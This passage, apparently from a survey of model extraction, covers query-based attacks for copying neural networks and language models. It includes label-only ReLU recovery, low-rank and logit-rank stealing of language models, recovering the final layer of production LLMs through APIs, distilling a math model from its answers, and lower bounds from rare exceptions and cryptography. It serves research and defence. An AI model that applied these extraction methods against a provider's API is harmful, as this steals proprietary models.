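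In deeper networks, the boundary of a later neuron bends and can enclose a small region that random lines miss. Some deep networks contain cryptographic functions that make them hard to learn even with queries, so a proof for deeper networks needs stronger conditions. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives such a proof for multi-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed even power of at least 4 instead of applying ReLU. The algorithm uses the network's exact outputs and succeeds with probability at least 0.99. The attacker can convert the result into a ReLU network with a small average squared error on Gaussian inputs. For a fixed depth, the number of queries is polynomial in the width, but the exponent grows with the square of the depth, so the bound quickly becomes impractical as depth increases.

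*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding a single ReLU neuron that approximates the query answers well, even when no such neuron fits them exactly. The number of queries it uses is nearly optimal.

### Recovering an unknown architecture

Shen and colleagues removed the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. In their attack, the attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. If the guess is too large, the weights from the nonexistent neurons to the next layer come out as zero, and the number of zeros shows how far the guess exceeds the true width. In a second version, the attacker looks for pairs of inputs that give equal outputs only when the guess is right.

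These signals are easy to recognise. In a network with hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, the quantity that the first version measures fell by about seven orders of magnitude as soon as the guessed width exceeded the true width of either of the first two layers. The attack found the correct architecture for every network tested. The largest network in the main results, a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, had about 55,000 parameters. The second version recovered it with about 8.4 million queries in 44 minutes.

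Not knowing the architecture made little difference to the number of queries or the running time. For a network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, the second version took about 560,000 queries and 59 seconds. The 2020 attack, which was given the architecture, took about 690,000 queries and 40 seconds. The first version was less efficient, and for three of the smaller networks the researchers supplied the correct signs instead of recovering them.

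### Recovery from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can locate the network's decision boundary by binary search between inputs with different labels. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. With two features, the pieces are straight segments, and each bend lies on the line along which some neuron switches. Two different bends from the same neuron determine that line, and therefore the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. The attacker first has to work out which bends belong to the same neuron.

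Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, describe how this line of work developed. The first label-only attack of this type, published in 2024, took exponential time to find the signs. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers published a method that they presented as polynomial. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that this method can need a number of queries exponential in the network's depth, because some neurons are on for almost every input and the attacker almost never finds a bend that reveals them. The paper also gives an algorithm that can recover networks with such neurons.

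Later work made individual steps faster. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the grouping of bends by several orders of magnitude. Its tests include LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for images. *Normal Alignment* (2026) finds all the signs in polynomial time.

Ito and colleagues found a way to recover most signs without extra queries. Only on the side of a bend where the neuron is on do its weights help determine which way the decision boundary faces. The boundary therefore tends to line up more closely with those weights, in one direction or the other, on that side. Comparing the two sides is unreliable at a single bend but informative when averaged over many.

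They tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Using 50 bends per neuron, they found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, while the 2025 method found 337 from the same bends. For this test, the researchers supplied the neurons' exact weights up to sign and an exact copy of the earlier layers.

A complete attack has to work with its own imperfect estimates, and errors in early layers carry over to later ones. Some weights also have no effect at any bend of the neuron they lead to, because the neuron they come from is always off there. Ito and colleagues recover these weights from bends one layer later.

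Their complete attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on pictures of digits or clothing. For each six-layer network it used 400,000 bends, each of which takes many queries to locate and measure. It recovered all the neurons except those that are never or almost never on. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks, since an earlier demonstration had used artificially constructed weights.

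The copies matched more than 98% of the labels on 100,000 inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but this doesn't show how well they match on real pictures. The attack still assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any list of real numbers. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, would limit how precisely an attacker could locate the boundary.

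## Language models of low rank

An automaton accepts or rejects a string, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The table in L\* can hold numbers as well as labels. The *Hankel matrix* of the target is the infinite version of this table, with a row for every prefix and a column for every continuation. Each cell holds the target's value for the prefix followed by the continuation.

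L\* treats two prefixes as the same state when their rows are equal. When the entries are numbers, every row may be different, so the learner instead checks whether it can produce a row by multiplying other rows by constants and adding the results. The *rank* of the matrix is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others in this way, and it takes the place of the number of states. An automaton with n states has at most n different rows, so its rank is at most n. But a matrix of low rank can have infinitely many different rows.

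### A source of rank 2

Suppose a source picks one of two coins at random and then flips only that coin, writing a or b after each flip. One coin gives a with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An outsider sees the letters but not the coin. Let the value of a string be the probability that the output begins with it. The value of aa, for example, is the average of 0.8² and 0.2², or 0.34. Part of the Hankel matrix looks like this, where ε is the empty string:

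| Prefix | Followed by ε | Followed by a | Followed by b | Followed by aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| aa | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.2056 |

The row for b is the row for ε minus the row for a. The row for aa is the row for a minus 0.16 times the row for ε. Each further a makes the first coin more likely, so the rows for a, aa, aaa and so on never repeat, but every row is a linear combination of the rows for ε and a.

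The learner also needs to know what happens to these two rows when it appends a symbol:

- ε followed by a gives the row for a.
- ε followed by b gives the row for ε minus the row for a.
- a followed by a gives the row for a minus 0.16 times the row for ε.
- a followed by b gives 0.16 times the row for ε.

These rules, together with the two rows' values in the ε column (1 and 0.5), form a *weighted automaton*, also known as a multiplicity automaton. For example, appending b to aa gives a row equal to 0.16 times the row for a, so the value of aab is 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. The number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for a function equals the rank of the function's Hankel matrix.

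In the 1990s, Francesco Bergadano and Stefano Varricchio showed that a learner can identify any weighted automaton in polynomial time using equivalence queries and membership queries that return the value of a chosen string. Amos Beimel and co-workers later gave a simpler method with better bounds. The learner keeps some prefixes and an equal number of continuations, chosen so that no row of the resulting square table is a linear combination of the others. It then finds the automaton's update rules by solving linear equations.

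After a counterexample, the learner uses binary search to find a symbol at which the hypothesis first predicts a wrong row. The true row isn't a combination of the rows already in the table, so adding it increases the table's rank by one. A target of rank r therefore takes about r equivalence queries. With k symbols, the table has about $(1+k)r^2$ cells, and each takes one membership query to fill. Each step of a binary search compares up to r values, so counterexamples of length up to m add about $r^2\log_2 m$ queries over the whole run. For rank 100, ten symbols and counterexamples of 1,000 symbols, the total is about 210,000 membership queries.

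Beimel and co-workers also applied the method to decision trees. A tree's output is a sum with one term for each approving leaf, and each term is the product of a test on the prefix and a test on the continuation. A tree with 16 approving leaves therefore has rank at most 16, no matter where the input is split.

### Learning from sampled continuations

Users of a text generator usually receive a sample of text, not the probability of a whole string. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner with this kind of access. In a *conditional query*, the learner chooses a prefix and receives a continuation drawn from the target's distribution given that prefix.

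Their main targets were *hidden Markov models*, which were among the earliest language models. These models move at random between hidden states and emit symbols that depend on the current state. The two-coin source is a hidden Markov model with two states, and it always stays in the state where it starts.

More generally, Kakade and colleagues define the rank of a distribution over strings of length T. For each t, take the matrix with a row for each prefix of length t and a column for each possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of the continuation given the prefix. The distribution has rank at most S if all these matrices do. Dividing each row of a Hankel matrix by the probability of its prefix gives these conditional probabilities without changing the rank. A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S. Given the hidden state, the continuation doesn't depend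 on the earlier text, so every row is a weighted average of S fixed rows, one for each state.

Letting the learner choose the prefix can make a hard problem easy. Suppose a source outputs 30 random bits and then one more, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions were 1, and 0 otherwise. The source flips this last bit with probability 10%. A hidden Markov model can represent this source with a number of states proportional to T, but researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions from random samples when the strings are long. With conditional queries, the learner can submit a prefix that has a 1 in a single position and 0 everywhere else. Unless the source flips it, the next bit is 1 if that position is secret and 0 if it is not. Submitting each of the 30 prefixes 15 times and taking the majority answer uses 450 queries and finds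 every secret position with probability about 99.9%.

Kakade and colleagues extended L\* to all low-rank distributions over two symbols, if the learner can query exact conditional probabilities. Their algorithm replaces equivalence queries with random tests on strings drawn from the target.

A learner that sees only sampled continuations has to estimate the probabilities. If the chosen rows are nearly parallel, small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the update rules. The guarantee for this setting therefore depends on the distribution's *fidelity*, which roughly measures how well separated the rows are after a suitable rescaling. Some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, which makes the bound on the running time exponential. Kakade and colleagues left open whether an efficient method exists for every low-rank distribution.

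### Stealing any low-rank model

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proved that conditional queries are enough to learn any low-rank language model efficiently. For a target of rank S over O symbols and strings of length T, the algorithm uses a number of conditional queries polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, it outputs a copy within *total variation distance* η of the target. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of strings. If η = 0.01, the probability that a single generated string passes any given test differs by at most one percentage point between the copy and the original.

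The algorithm first estimates next-symbol probabilities by submitting a prefix many times and counting which symbol comes next. It multiplies these estimates to estimate the probability of a longer string. It stores and reuses each estimate so that they all describe one distribution close to the target.

The algorithm then chooses up to S prefixes of each length to represent the others. In the two-coin example, the first coin is in use with probability 94% after aa, 50% after ab and 6% after bb. If the algorithm chooses aa and bb, it can write the row for ab as half of each. If it chooses aa and ab, it must write the row for bb as twice the row for ab minus the row for aa, which magnifies any errors. Liu and Moitra look for a *barycentric spanner*, a set of rows that can be combined to produce the others with coefficients no larger than a small constant. The algorithm searches a random sample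 of prefixes, so the set it finds works for nearly all prefixes the target is likely to generate, but may not work for rare ones.

Each row has exponentially many entries, one for every continuation. The algorithm samples a manageable number of continuations and weights them so that distances between combinations of the shortened rows stay close to the true distances.

The copy generates text one symbol at a time. It represents the text so far as a combination of the chosen rows, and after each symbol it must find a new combination of the rows chosen for the next length. Doing this naively lets the coefficients and errors grow exponentially. Moving the result back to the nearest combination with small coefficients limits the coefficients, but it can double the error under the usual measure of distance. If this happened at every symbol, the error could grow by a factor of about a billion over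 30 symbols.

Liu and Moitra's main improvement is to measure distance by *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose the true distribution p is among the permitted combinations and q is the current estimate. Replacing q with the permitted combination that has the smallest divergence from q can't increase the divergence between p and the estimate. Errors from successive symbols then add up instead of multiplying, and the algorithm no longer needs high fidelity. But the copy has to solve an optimisation problem for every symbol it generates.

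None of these steps needs an equivalence query, because the theorem requires only closeness in distribution. The attacker also doesn't need to collect realistic inputs, because the error is measured on text that the target generates.

But this is text that the model would generate without a prompt, whereas customers write their own prompts. A copy can answer every prompt in a set completely wrongly and still meet the guarantee, if the model would produce those prompts with total probability below η. One such set is the prompts that contain a long secret password.

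### Rank in probabilities and rank in logits

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) explain in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that the probability matrices of real language models don't have low rank, so Liu and Moitra's theorem doesn't apply to these models. In a large sample of passages, a continuation that is likely after one passage is almost impossible after the others. The large entries of different rows are therefore in different columns, and no row is close to a combination of the rest.

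The model's *logits* have more structure. These are the scores it converts into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers subtract the average logit from each one.

A model that copies its input shows how different the two kinds of rank can be. Suppose it reads 30 random bits and then repeats them, getting each bit right with probability 0.99. Each of the $2^{30}$ possible inputs has a different most likely continuation, and the probability matrix has rank $2^{30}$, over a billion. But each possible next bit has a logit of about 2.3 if it matches the corresponding input bit and −2.3 if it doesn't. If we write the input as 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, every logit is a multiple of one of them, so the logit matrix has rank 30.

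In an earlier paper, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty measured this rank in open models with one to seven billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families. Each row of their matrix corresponds to a prefix, and each column corresponds to a continuation paired with a possible next token. They used up to 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 continuations, taken from sources such as Wikipedia, and usually kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation.

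No real matrix of this kind has exactly low rank. How closely a low-rank matrix can approximate it depends on its *singular values*, which measure how much each additional unit of rank contributes. In these models, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. If α is above ½, some fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however large the matrix, but if α is below ½, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. For most of the trained models, including OLMo-7b (0.536), α was slightly above ½. For OLMo-1b before training it was 0.374, so the approximate low-rank structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

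The evidence that α stays above ½ for all possible texts is weaker. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in parts of the matrix with as few as a sixteenth of the entries, but they also report that it tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, and 0.536 is already close to ½. Even if α stays at 0.536, the relative error shrinks only in proportion to $r^{-0.036}$, so halving it takes a rank about 230 million times as large.

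The approximation is still good enough to generate text. In one experiment, Golowich and colleagues wrote a target prompt's row as a combination of the rows of 40,000 other prompts. They then generated 15 tokens by querying OLMo-1b only on the other prompts and combining its logits. The results were closer to OLMo-1b's own predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint were, even when the other prompts were random sequences of tokens. With random prompts, however, the text was less natural.

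Finding the coefficients required queries on the target prompt. However, the relationships between prompts were similar across trained models, so Golowich and colleagues expect an attacker could calculate the coefficients on another model. They left this for future work.

### A learning theorem for approximate logit rank

A model of exact logit rank d works like a weighted automaton whose final scores pass through the exponential step. It keeps d numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the latest token, and computes the next logits from the result. Random samples aren't enough to learn such models efficiently, because even a rank-2 model can represent the noisy secret-position problem. Golowich and colleagues therefore assume that the learner can query a prefix of its choice and receive the logits of every possible next token.

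Their algorithm is closer to L\* than Liu and Moitra's is. It starts with a few continuations as columns and builds a provisional copy from them. It then generates text from the target and tests whether the copy predicts the right logits. When a test fails, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the error as a new column and starts again. In a space of d dimensions, only about d continuations can reveal a substantially new direction, up to logarithmic factors, so the algorithm can add only a limited number of columns for each position in the text.

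KL projection is no longer efficient, because the exponential step makes it a much harder optimisation problem. Instead, each time the copy generates a token, it recalculates its coefficients for all earlier positions and uses linear programming to keep them small.

The theorem also covers models whose logit rank is only approximately low. A learner that chooses its queries could query strings where the approximation is bad. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by querying only strings made from two pieces of text that the target generated, with an arbitrary token after each piece. The approximation then only needs to be good on average over such strings.

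The theorem assumes that a rank-d approximation has an error of at most $1/d^{C}$ for a sufficiently large constant C, but the measured error in OLMo2-1b fell roughly as $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces the error by only 37%, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the model used to motivate it.

Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With rank 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd text, such as "he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

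### From theorems to a commercial model

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers used low rank to recover the last layer of production language models through their APIs. This layer multiplies a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers by a fixed matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logits for the next token therefore always lie in a space with only a few thousand dimensions, which an attacker can find with enough queries. This low rank concerns only one token at a time. Golowich and colleagues show that it doesn't imply low rank for longer continuations, so recovering the last layer doesn't give the attacker the rest of the model.

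Nobody in this line of work has copied a whole commercial model with a proven guarantee. A polynomial bound can also be impractically large. Liu and Moitra's copy stores a shortened row for every chosen prefix followed by every possible token. With rank 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, that is about ten billion rows, which must all be estimated using queries.

Commercial APIs may also reveal too little. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, note that production APIs typically return log-probabilities for only the K most likely tokens, where K is often 5 or 20. They calculate how much this leaves unknown at a single position in the text.

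Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and an API returns only the relative weights of the top two, 8 and 1. Each of the other eight tokens can have any weight up to 1, so their combined probability could be anything from 0 to 8/17. Two distributions consistent with the output can therefore be 0.47 apart in total variation distance. If the API returns probabilities instead, the attacker knows the combined probability of the hidden tokens but not how it is divided among them.

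For a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on mathematics problems, with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the average uncertainty at K = 20 was 0.908 with relative scores and 0.176 with actual probabilities. The uncertainty was calculated separately for each position. An attacker might be able to reduce it by using low-rank structure to combine answers from different positions, but Nie and colleagues don't analyse such attacks.

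Hiding these scores does much less to protect what the model can do. Nie and colleagues trained copies of the mathematics model, starting from the same base model as the original. The original solved 44.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and the base model 4.0%. The table shows the results of training on similar problems with different kinds of answers from the original:

| What the attacker receives | Copy's accuracy | Share of the original's improvement |
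|---|---|---|
| Scores of the top tokens | 8.8% | 12% |
| Scores of all tokens | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 worked solutions written by the model | 43.0% | 96% |

In the first two cases, the attacker saw scores for the supplied text but no solutions written by the original model. The copy trained on all the scores closed 99% of the KL gap to the original on Wikipedia text but recovered only 56% of the improvement in mathematics. A copy can therefore closely match the original's distribution on one kind of text without matching its ability on another.

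The copy trained on worked solutions did much better, even though it was trained using only the text that a chatbot normally gives its customers. It wasn't guaranteed to match the original's probabilities, but an attacker who wants a model that solves mathematics problems doesn't need that guarantee. Starting from the same base model probably made copying easier, and Nie and colleagues didn't measure how much mathematical ability an attacker could recover with a different base model.

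## Classifiers with rare exceptions: lower bounds on the number of queries

Suppose a lender's model looks at 30 yes-or-no features. It approves every applicant who has a guarantor and rejects everyone else, except applicants with one secret combination of the other 29 features. A few queries are enough to find the guarantor rule, but the exception is much harder to find because there are $2^{29}$, or 536,870,912, combinations without a guarantor, and each rejection rules out only one of them.

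The same obstacle made it hard to find passwords in automata and long terms in rule sets. Learning theorists have developed measures for detecting it in any class, and *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) covers eight of them.

### Targets with a common core

Angluin's general N − 1 bound, introduced earlier, applies to classes like the lender's. If $L_i$ is the set of inputs that target i labels positive, the bound requires every pair of the N targets to overlap in the same set:

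$$L_i \cap L_j = L_\cap \quad \text{whenever } i \neq j.$$

We call $L_\cap$ the common core. For the lender, the core contains all combinations with a guarantor, and each of the 536,870,912 possible exceptions gives one target. The learner therefore needs at least 536,870,911 queries in the worst case, counting membership and equivalence queries together, unless it is allowed to propose the core.

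To prove this, Angluin has the adversary answer as if the target were the core alone. An input outside the core is positive for at most one target, since any input that is positive for two targets belongs to the core. Labeling it negative therefore eliminates at most one target. When the learner proposes a hypothesis, the adversary returns an input on which the hypothesis and the core differ. This eliminates no targets if the input is in the core, because all N targets are positive there, and at most one otherwise.

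If equivalence queries return only yes or no, the bound holds even for a learner that may propose the core. A parallel lemma covers exceptions in the other direction, such as one secret applicant whom the lender rejects even though the applicant has a guarantor.

More exceptions don't lower the worst-case number of membership queries. If the lender has exactly ten exceptions, the adversary can answer "rejected" until only eleven combinations are left and then answer "approved" ten times, so the learner again needs N − 1 queries.

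Choosing queries at random doesn't help much either. *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning* (Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande, 2026) notes that finding a single positive input among N takes on the order of N queries, even if the learner may fail a third of the time. A quantum learner needs only on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ queries, or about 23,000 for the lender, but the model would have to accept many inputs in superposition, which an ordinary API doesn't do.

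### Teaching dimension and extended teaching dimension

Another way to measure a class is to ask how many examples a helpful teacher would need. A *teaching set* for a function f is a set of inputs whose labels under f rule out every other function in the class. The *teaching dimension* of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for the function that is hardest to teach:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{f \in C}\ \min\{|S| : \text{no other } g \in C \text{ agrees with } f \text{ on } S\}.$$

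A learner that uses only membership queries can't do better than this in the worst case. Once it has identified the target, the inputs it queried must form a teaching set, because otherwise another function would still fit the answers.

For the 16 functions that are each positive on exactly one 4-bit string, the teaching dimension is 1, because the teacher can show the positive string. But the learner has to find that string, which can take 15 queries.

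Tibor Hegedűs's *extended teaching dimension* accounts for the search. It considers every function h on the inputs, including those outside the class, and counts the labels needed until at most one member of the class agrees with h:

$$\mathrm{ETD}(C) = \max_{h}\ \min\{|S| : \text{at most one } f \in C \text{ agrees with } h \text{ on } S\}.$$

For the single-positive class on 4-bit strings, the hardest h is negative everywhere. Each label under this h rules out one of the 16 candidates, so 15 labels are needed to leave only one. Any other h is positive on some input, and the label of that input alone leaves at most one candidate. The extended teaching dimension is therefore 15, or $2^n - 1$ for n-bit strings.

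This number is also a lower bound on membership queries, because an adversary can answer according to the hardest h. With fewer than ETD(C) answers, at least two members of the class still fit. The survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* gives bounds in both directions:

$$\max(\mathrm{ETD},\ \log_2|C|) \ \leq\ \text{queries needed} \ \leq\ \frac{\mathrm{ETD}}{\log_2 \mathrm{ETD}}\log_2|C| + \mathrm{ETD}.$$

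The term $\log_2|C|$ appears in the lower bound because each label carries at most one bit. For three small classes, the measures are:

| Class | TD | ETD | Bounds on queries | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the numbers 1 to 16 | 2 | 2 | 4 to 10 | 4 |
| Exactly one positive 4-bit string | 1 | 15 | 15 to 30 | 15 |
| At most one positive 4-bit string | 16 | 16 | 16 to 32 | 16 |

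The last class adds only the function that is negative everywhere, but this raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 16. One example can prove that an exception exists, but proving that there is none requires the labels of all 16 inputs.

The upper bound comes from a learner that keeps a list of all functions that fit the answers so far. If some input divides the list fairly evenly, the learner queries it. Otherwise, nearly all the functions on the list agree on the label of each input, and the learner takes their majority vote as h. It then queries at most ETD inputs, chosen so that at most one function in the class agrees with h on all of them. If every answer matches h, that function is the target. If an answer differs, it rules out nearly all the functions on the list.

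This method ignores computing time. Even when the class is small enough to write out in full, finding the smallest number of queries that always suffices is NP-complete. A simpler learner, which always queries the input that divides the list most evenly, needs at most $\ln|C|$ times the optimal number of queries.

### Certificates

When the learner can also make equivalence queries, the number of queries it needs depends on which hypotheses it may propose. The relevant measure is the size of a *certificate*, a set of labelled inputs that no small member of the class fits.

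The earlier fraud detector has two terms, "foreign and large" and "new device, gift card and night". Three labels prove that no monotone rule with a single term matches it. The detector flags a payment with only the first two features and another with only the last three, but not a payment with none of the five. A single term that flags the first two payments can require only features they share. They share none, so the term would flag the third payment too.

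The same idea works for more terms. *Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes* (Arias, Feigelson and colleagues, 2006) shows how to prove that a monotone function needs more than m terms. The certificate consists of one positive input for each of m + 1 terms, containing only that term's features, and the overlap of every two of these inputs. A formula with m terms would have to accept two of the positive inputs with the same term. That term would also accept their overlap, which the target rejects. For m = 20, the certificate has at most 231 inputs.

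In *How many queries are needed to learn?* (1996), Lisa Hellerstein and co-workers characterised the classes that a learner can identify with polynomially many queries of both kinds. Let $C_m$ be the members of the class with size at most m, and let the learner propose members up to some polynomially larger size. The learner can succeed with polynomially many queries exactly when every function beyond the permitted size, or outside the class altogether, has a polynomial-size certificate that no member of $C_m$ fits. If q is the size of the largest certificate needed, then

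$$q \ \leq\ \text{queries needed} \ \leq\ q\log_2|C_m|.$$

For the lower bound, suppose the learner may not propose some function f, and f has no certificate with fewer than q inputs. The adversary answers membership queries according to f. Every hypothesis the learner proposes differs from f on some input, and the adversary returns such an input as the counterexample. After fewer than q queries, some member of $C_m$ still fits all the answers, so it could be the target. The learner has not yet proposed this member, because it agrees with f on every counterexample.

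For the upper bound, the learner applies the majority-vote strategy described earlier to the members of $C_m$. If it isn't allowed to propose the majority vote, that function has a certificate, and the learner asks for the labels of the inputs in the certificate. The target is in $C_m$, so it must disagree with the majority on at least one of these inputs. The label of that input eliminates at least half the candidates, as a counterexample would. Each halving takes at most q queries.

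For monotone formulas with 20 terms over 30 features, this gives up to 231 × 600 = 138,600 queries, while Angluin's method needs at most 621. The theorem is more useful for determining whether a polynomial number of queries can suffice than for designing an attack.

Chase and Freitag (2019), in *Bounds in Query Learning*, tighten the upper bound by replacing $\log_2|C_m|$ with the Littlestone dimension. For the 16 functions with one positive string, the bound falls from 64 queries to 16, which is exact if the final, correct proposal counts as a query. If the learner may also propose the function that is negative everywhere, two labels are enough to rule out any other function outside the class, and the bound falls to two queries.

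Some classes have no small certificates. *Horn formulas* consist of rules such as "if a and b hold, then c holds", and a learner can identify them efficiently with both kinds of query. In a *renamable* Horn formula, some features may stand for their opposites, and the learner doesn't know which. Arias and colleagues prove that certificates for this larger class can be exponentially large, so no proper learner can learn it with polynomially many queries, even with unlimited computing power.

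### The cost of proper learning for DNF

A DNF formula can describe a simple rule with exceptions by using an extra term for each exceptional positive input. Without membership queries, a proper learner, which must propose DNF formulas, needs a very large number of counterexamples. In *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF*, Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues (2018) give a proper method that uses $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt n)}$ equivalence queries for formulas with polynomially many terms. This is close to optimal, since they prove that every proper method needs at least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n \log n})}$. An improper learner can do better, with a running time of $2^{\tilde O(n^{1/3})}$.

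The proper method uses what the paper calls a *seed*, a short list of conditions that, once fixed, leave a single conjunction to learn. A formula with s terms always has a seed with at most $2\sqrt{n \ln s}$ conditions, unless it is negative everywhere. If some term is short, its conditions can complete the seed. If all the terms are long, some condition appears in many of them, and making it false removes all those terms. Repeating this soon leaves a short term or only one term. The learner considers every possible seed, using counterexamples to discard the wrong ones and to find the conjunctions that go with the others.

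Hellerstein and colleagues left open whether DNF formulas have polynomial certificates. By the 1996 theorem, this is equivalent to whether polynomially many membership and equivalence queries are enough for proper learning.

The recent paper *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* reduces the running time for improperly learning a formula with k terms from polynomial in n and $2^k$ to polynomial in n and $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt k)}$, the first improvement since 1992. Ignoring smaller factors, a learner can now handle about $(\log n)^2$ terms in polynomial time, up from about $\log n$.

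The new method represents the formula as a weighted vote over combinations of conditions and learns the weights with the Winnow algorithm. A fixed set of combinations needs at least $2^{\Omega(k)}$ members to work for every target, so the learner uses membership queries to find combinations suited to the target. Starting from a positive input, it looks for most of a long term's conditions and adds the missing ones later. The method doesn't help an attacker find an exception through an API, because it needs an equivalence query to supply that positive input.

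### When 99.9% agreement is enough

These lower bounds require a perfect copy in the worst case. Suppose a model follows a simple rule except when t particular features have a secret combination of values, in which case it reverses the label. On uniformly random inputs, the exception applies with probability $2^{-t}$. Amazon's predictions cost 9 cents per 900 in the attacks on linear classifiers described earlier. At that price, the expected cost of finding one exceptional input by random queries would be:

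| Features in the trigger | Agreement without the exception | Average number of random queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 1,024 | 10 cents |
| 20 | 99.9999% | about 1.05 million | $105 |
| 30 | 99.9999999% | about 1.07 billion | $107,000 |

A thief content with 99.9% agreement can ignore all three exceptions. A thief who wants the ten-feature exception can use relatively few queries to find an input that triggers it, then flip that input's features one at a time to see which ones matter. Only the longer triggers offer substantial protection against a thief who must reproduce every exception, and a thief who can make a large number of queries could still find the 30-feature trigger.

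Checking a copy can be hard even if the target has no exceptions. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows this for *threshold circuits*, networks of gates that each output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a threshold. If a circuit of fixed depth (at least 2) with s gates can compute a function, then distinguishing that function from every other function that s + 1 gates can compute requires all $2^n$ labelled inputs.

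The extra gate can check whether the input matches one particular pattern and, if so, make the circuit give the wrong answer. Every input has such a circuit, and each label rules out at most one of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for an idealised transformer after adding one attention head and six numbers to its internal representation at each position. If the attacker knows that the target has only s gates, some targets have small teaching sets. The difficulty therefore depends on both the target and what the attacker can rule out.

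Allowing a fixed number of mistakes helps less than allowing a fixed percentage. With 30 features, an exact check takes all 1,073,741,824 labels. If the copy may be wrong on up to 1,000 inputs, the same construction with longer blocks of affected inputs shows that at least 524,288 labels are still needed. If it may be wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the construction shows only that at least 256 are needed. Random testing is then practical, because a copy that is wrong on more than 0.1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 2,996 random tests. However, a copy within the 0.1% limit can still be wrong on more than a million inputs.

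Exceptions can also increase the number of labels needed for an approximate copy when the attacker can query only a pool of sampled inputs. Wang and Dughmi describe a 2015 result by Hanneke and Yang based on the *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a base function and, for each input in the set, another function that differs from the base on that input but on no other input in the set. If an infinite class has a finite star number, the attacker needs on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ labels for an error of ε. If the star number is infinite, the attacker needs at least on the order of 1/ε. For 99.9% agreement, that is roughly a thousand labels, ignoring constant factors, so the attack still needs relatively few queries.

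Ordinary training can produce exceptions too. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to check binary addition, with extra supervision on the intermediate steps. Some of the models passed extensive training and validation checks without an error but made errors on a large held-out test set, and different models often failed on different inputs. A thief who copied such a model could miss its mistakes, as its developers did, because they are rare.

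## Classifiers that contain cryptography: lower bounds on computation

Rare exceptions protect a model because an attacker needs so many queries to find them. Other models are hard to copy because of the computation required, even though the attacker can easily afford the labels. Suppose a classifier is a circuit with 10,000 two-input gates over 1,000 yes-or-no features. There are at most about $2^{308{,}500}$ such circuits, so by the earlier bound for a reused pool, about 21 million random examples contain enough information for a copy with 1% error. Labeling them would cost about $2,100 at the price Amazon charged in the attacks on linear classifiers. The attacker must then compute a circuit that fits the examples, and nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time if the target contains a well-designed cipher.

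### Decryption as a classifier

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, treat an eavesdropper as a learner. She can encrypt messages of her own, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of the decryption function. If she could learn the function from such examples, she could read other people's messages. The function is simple enough that the holder of the key computes it with a small circuit.

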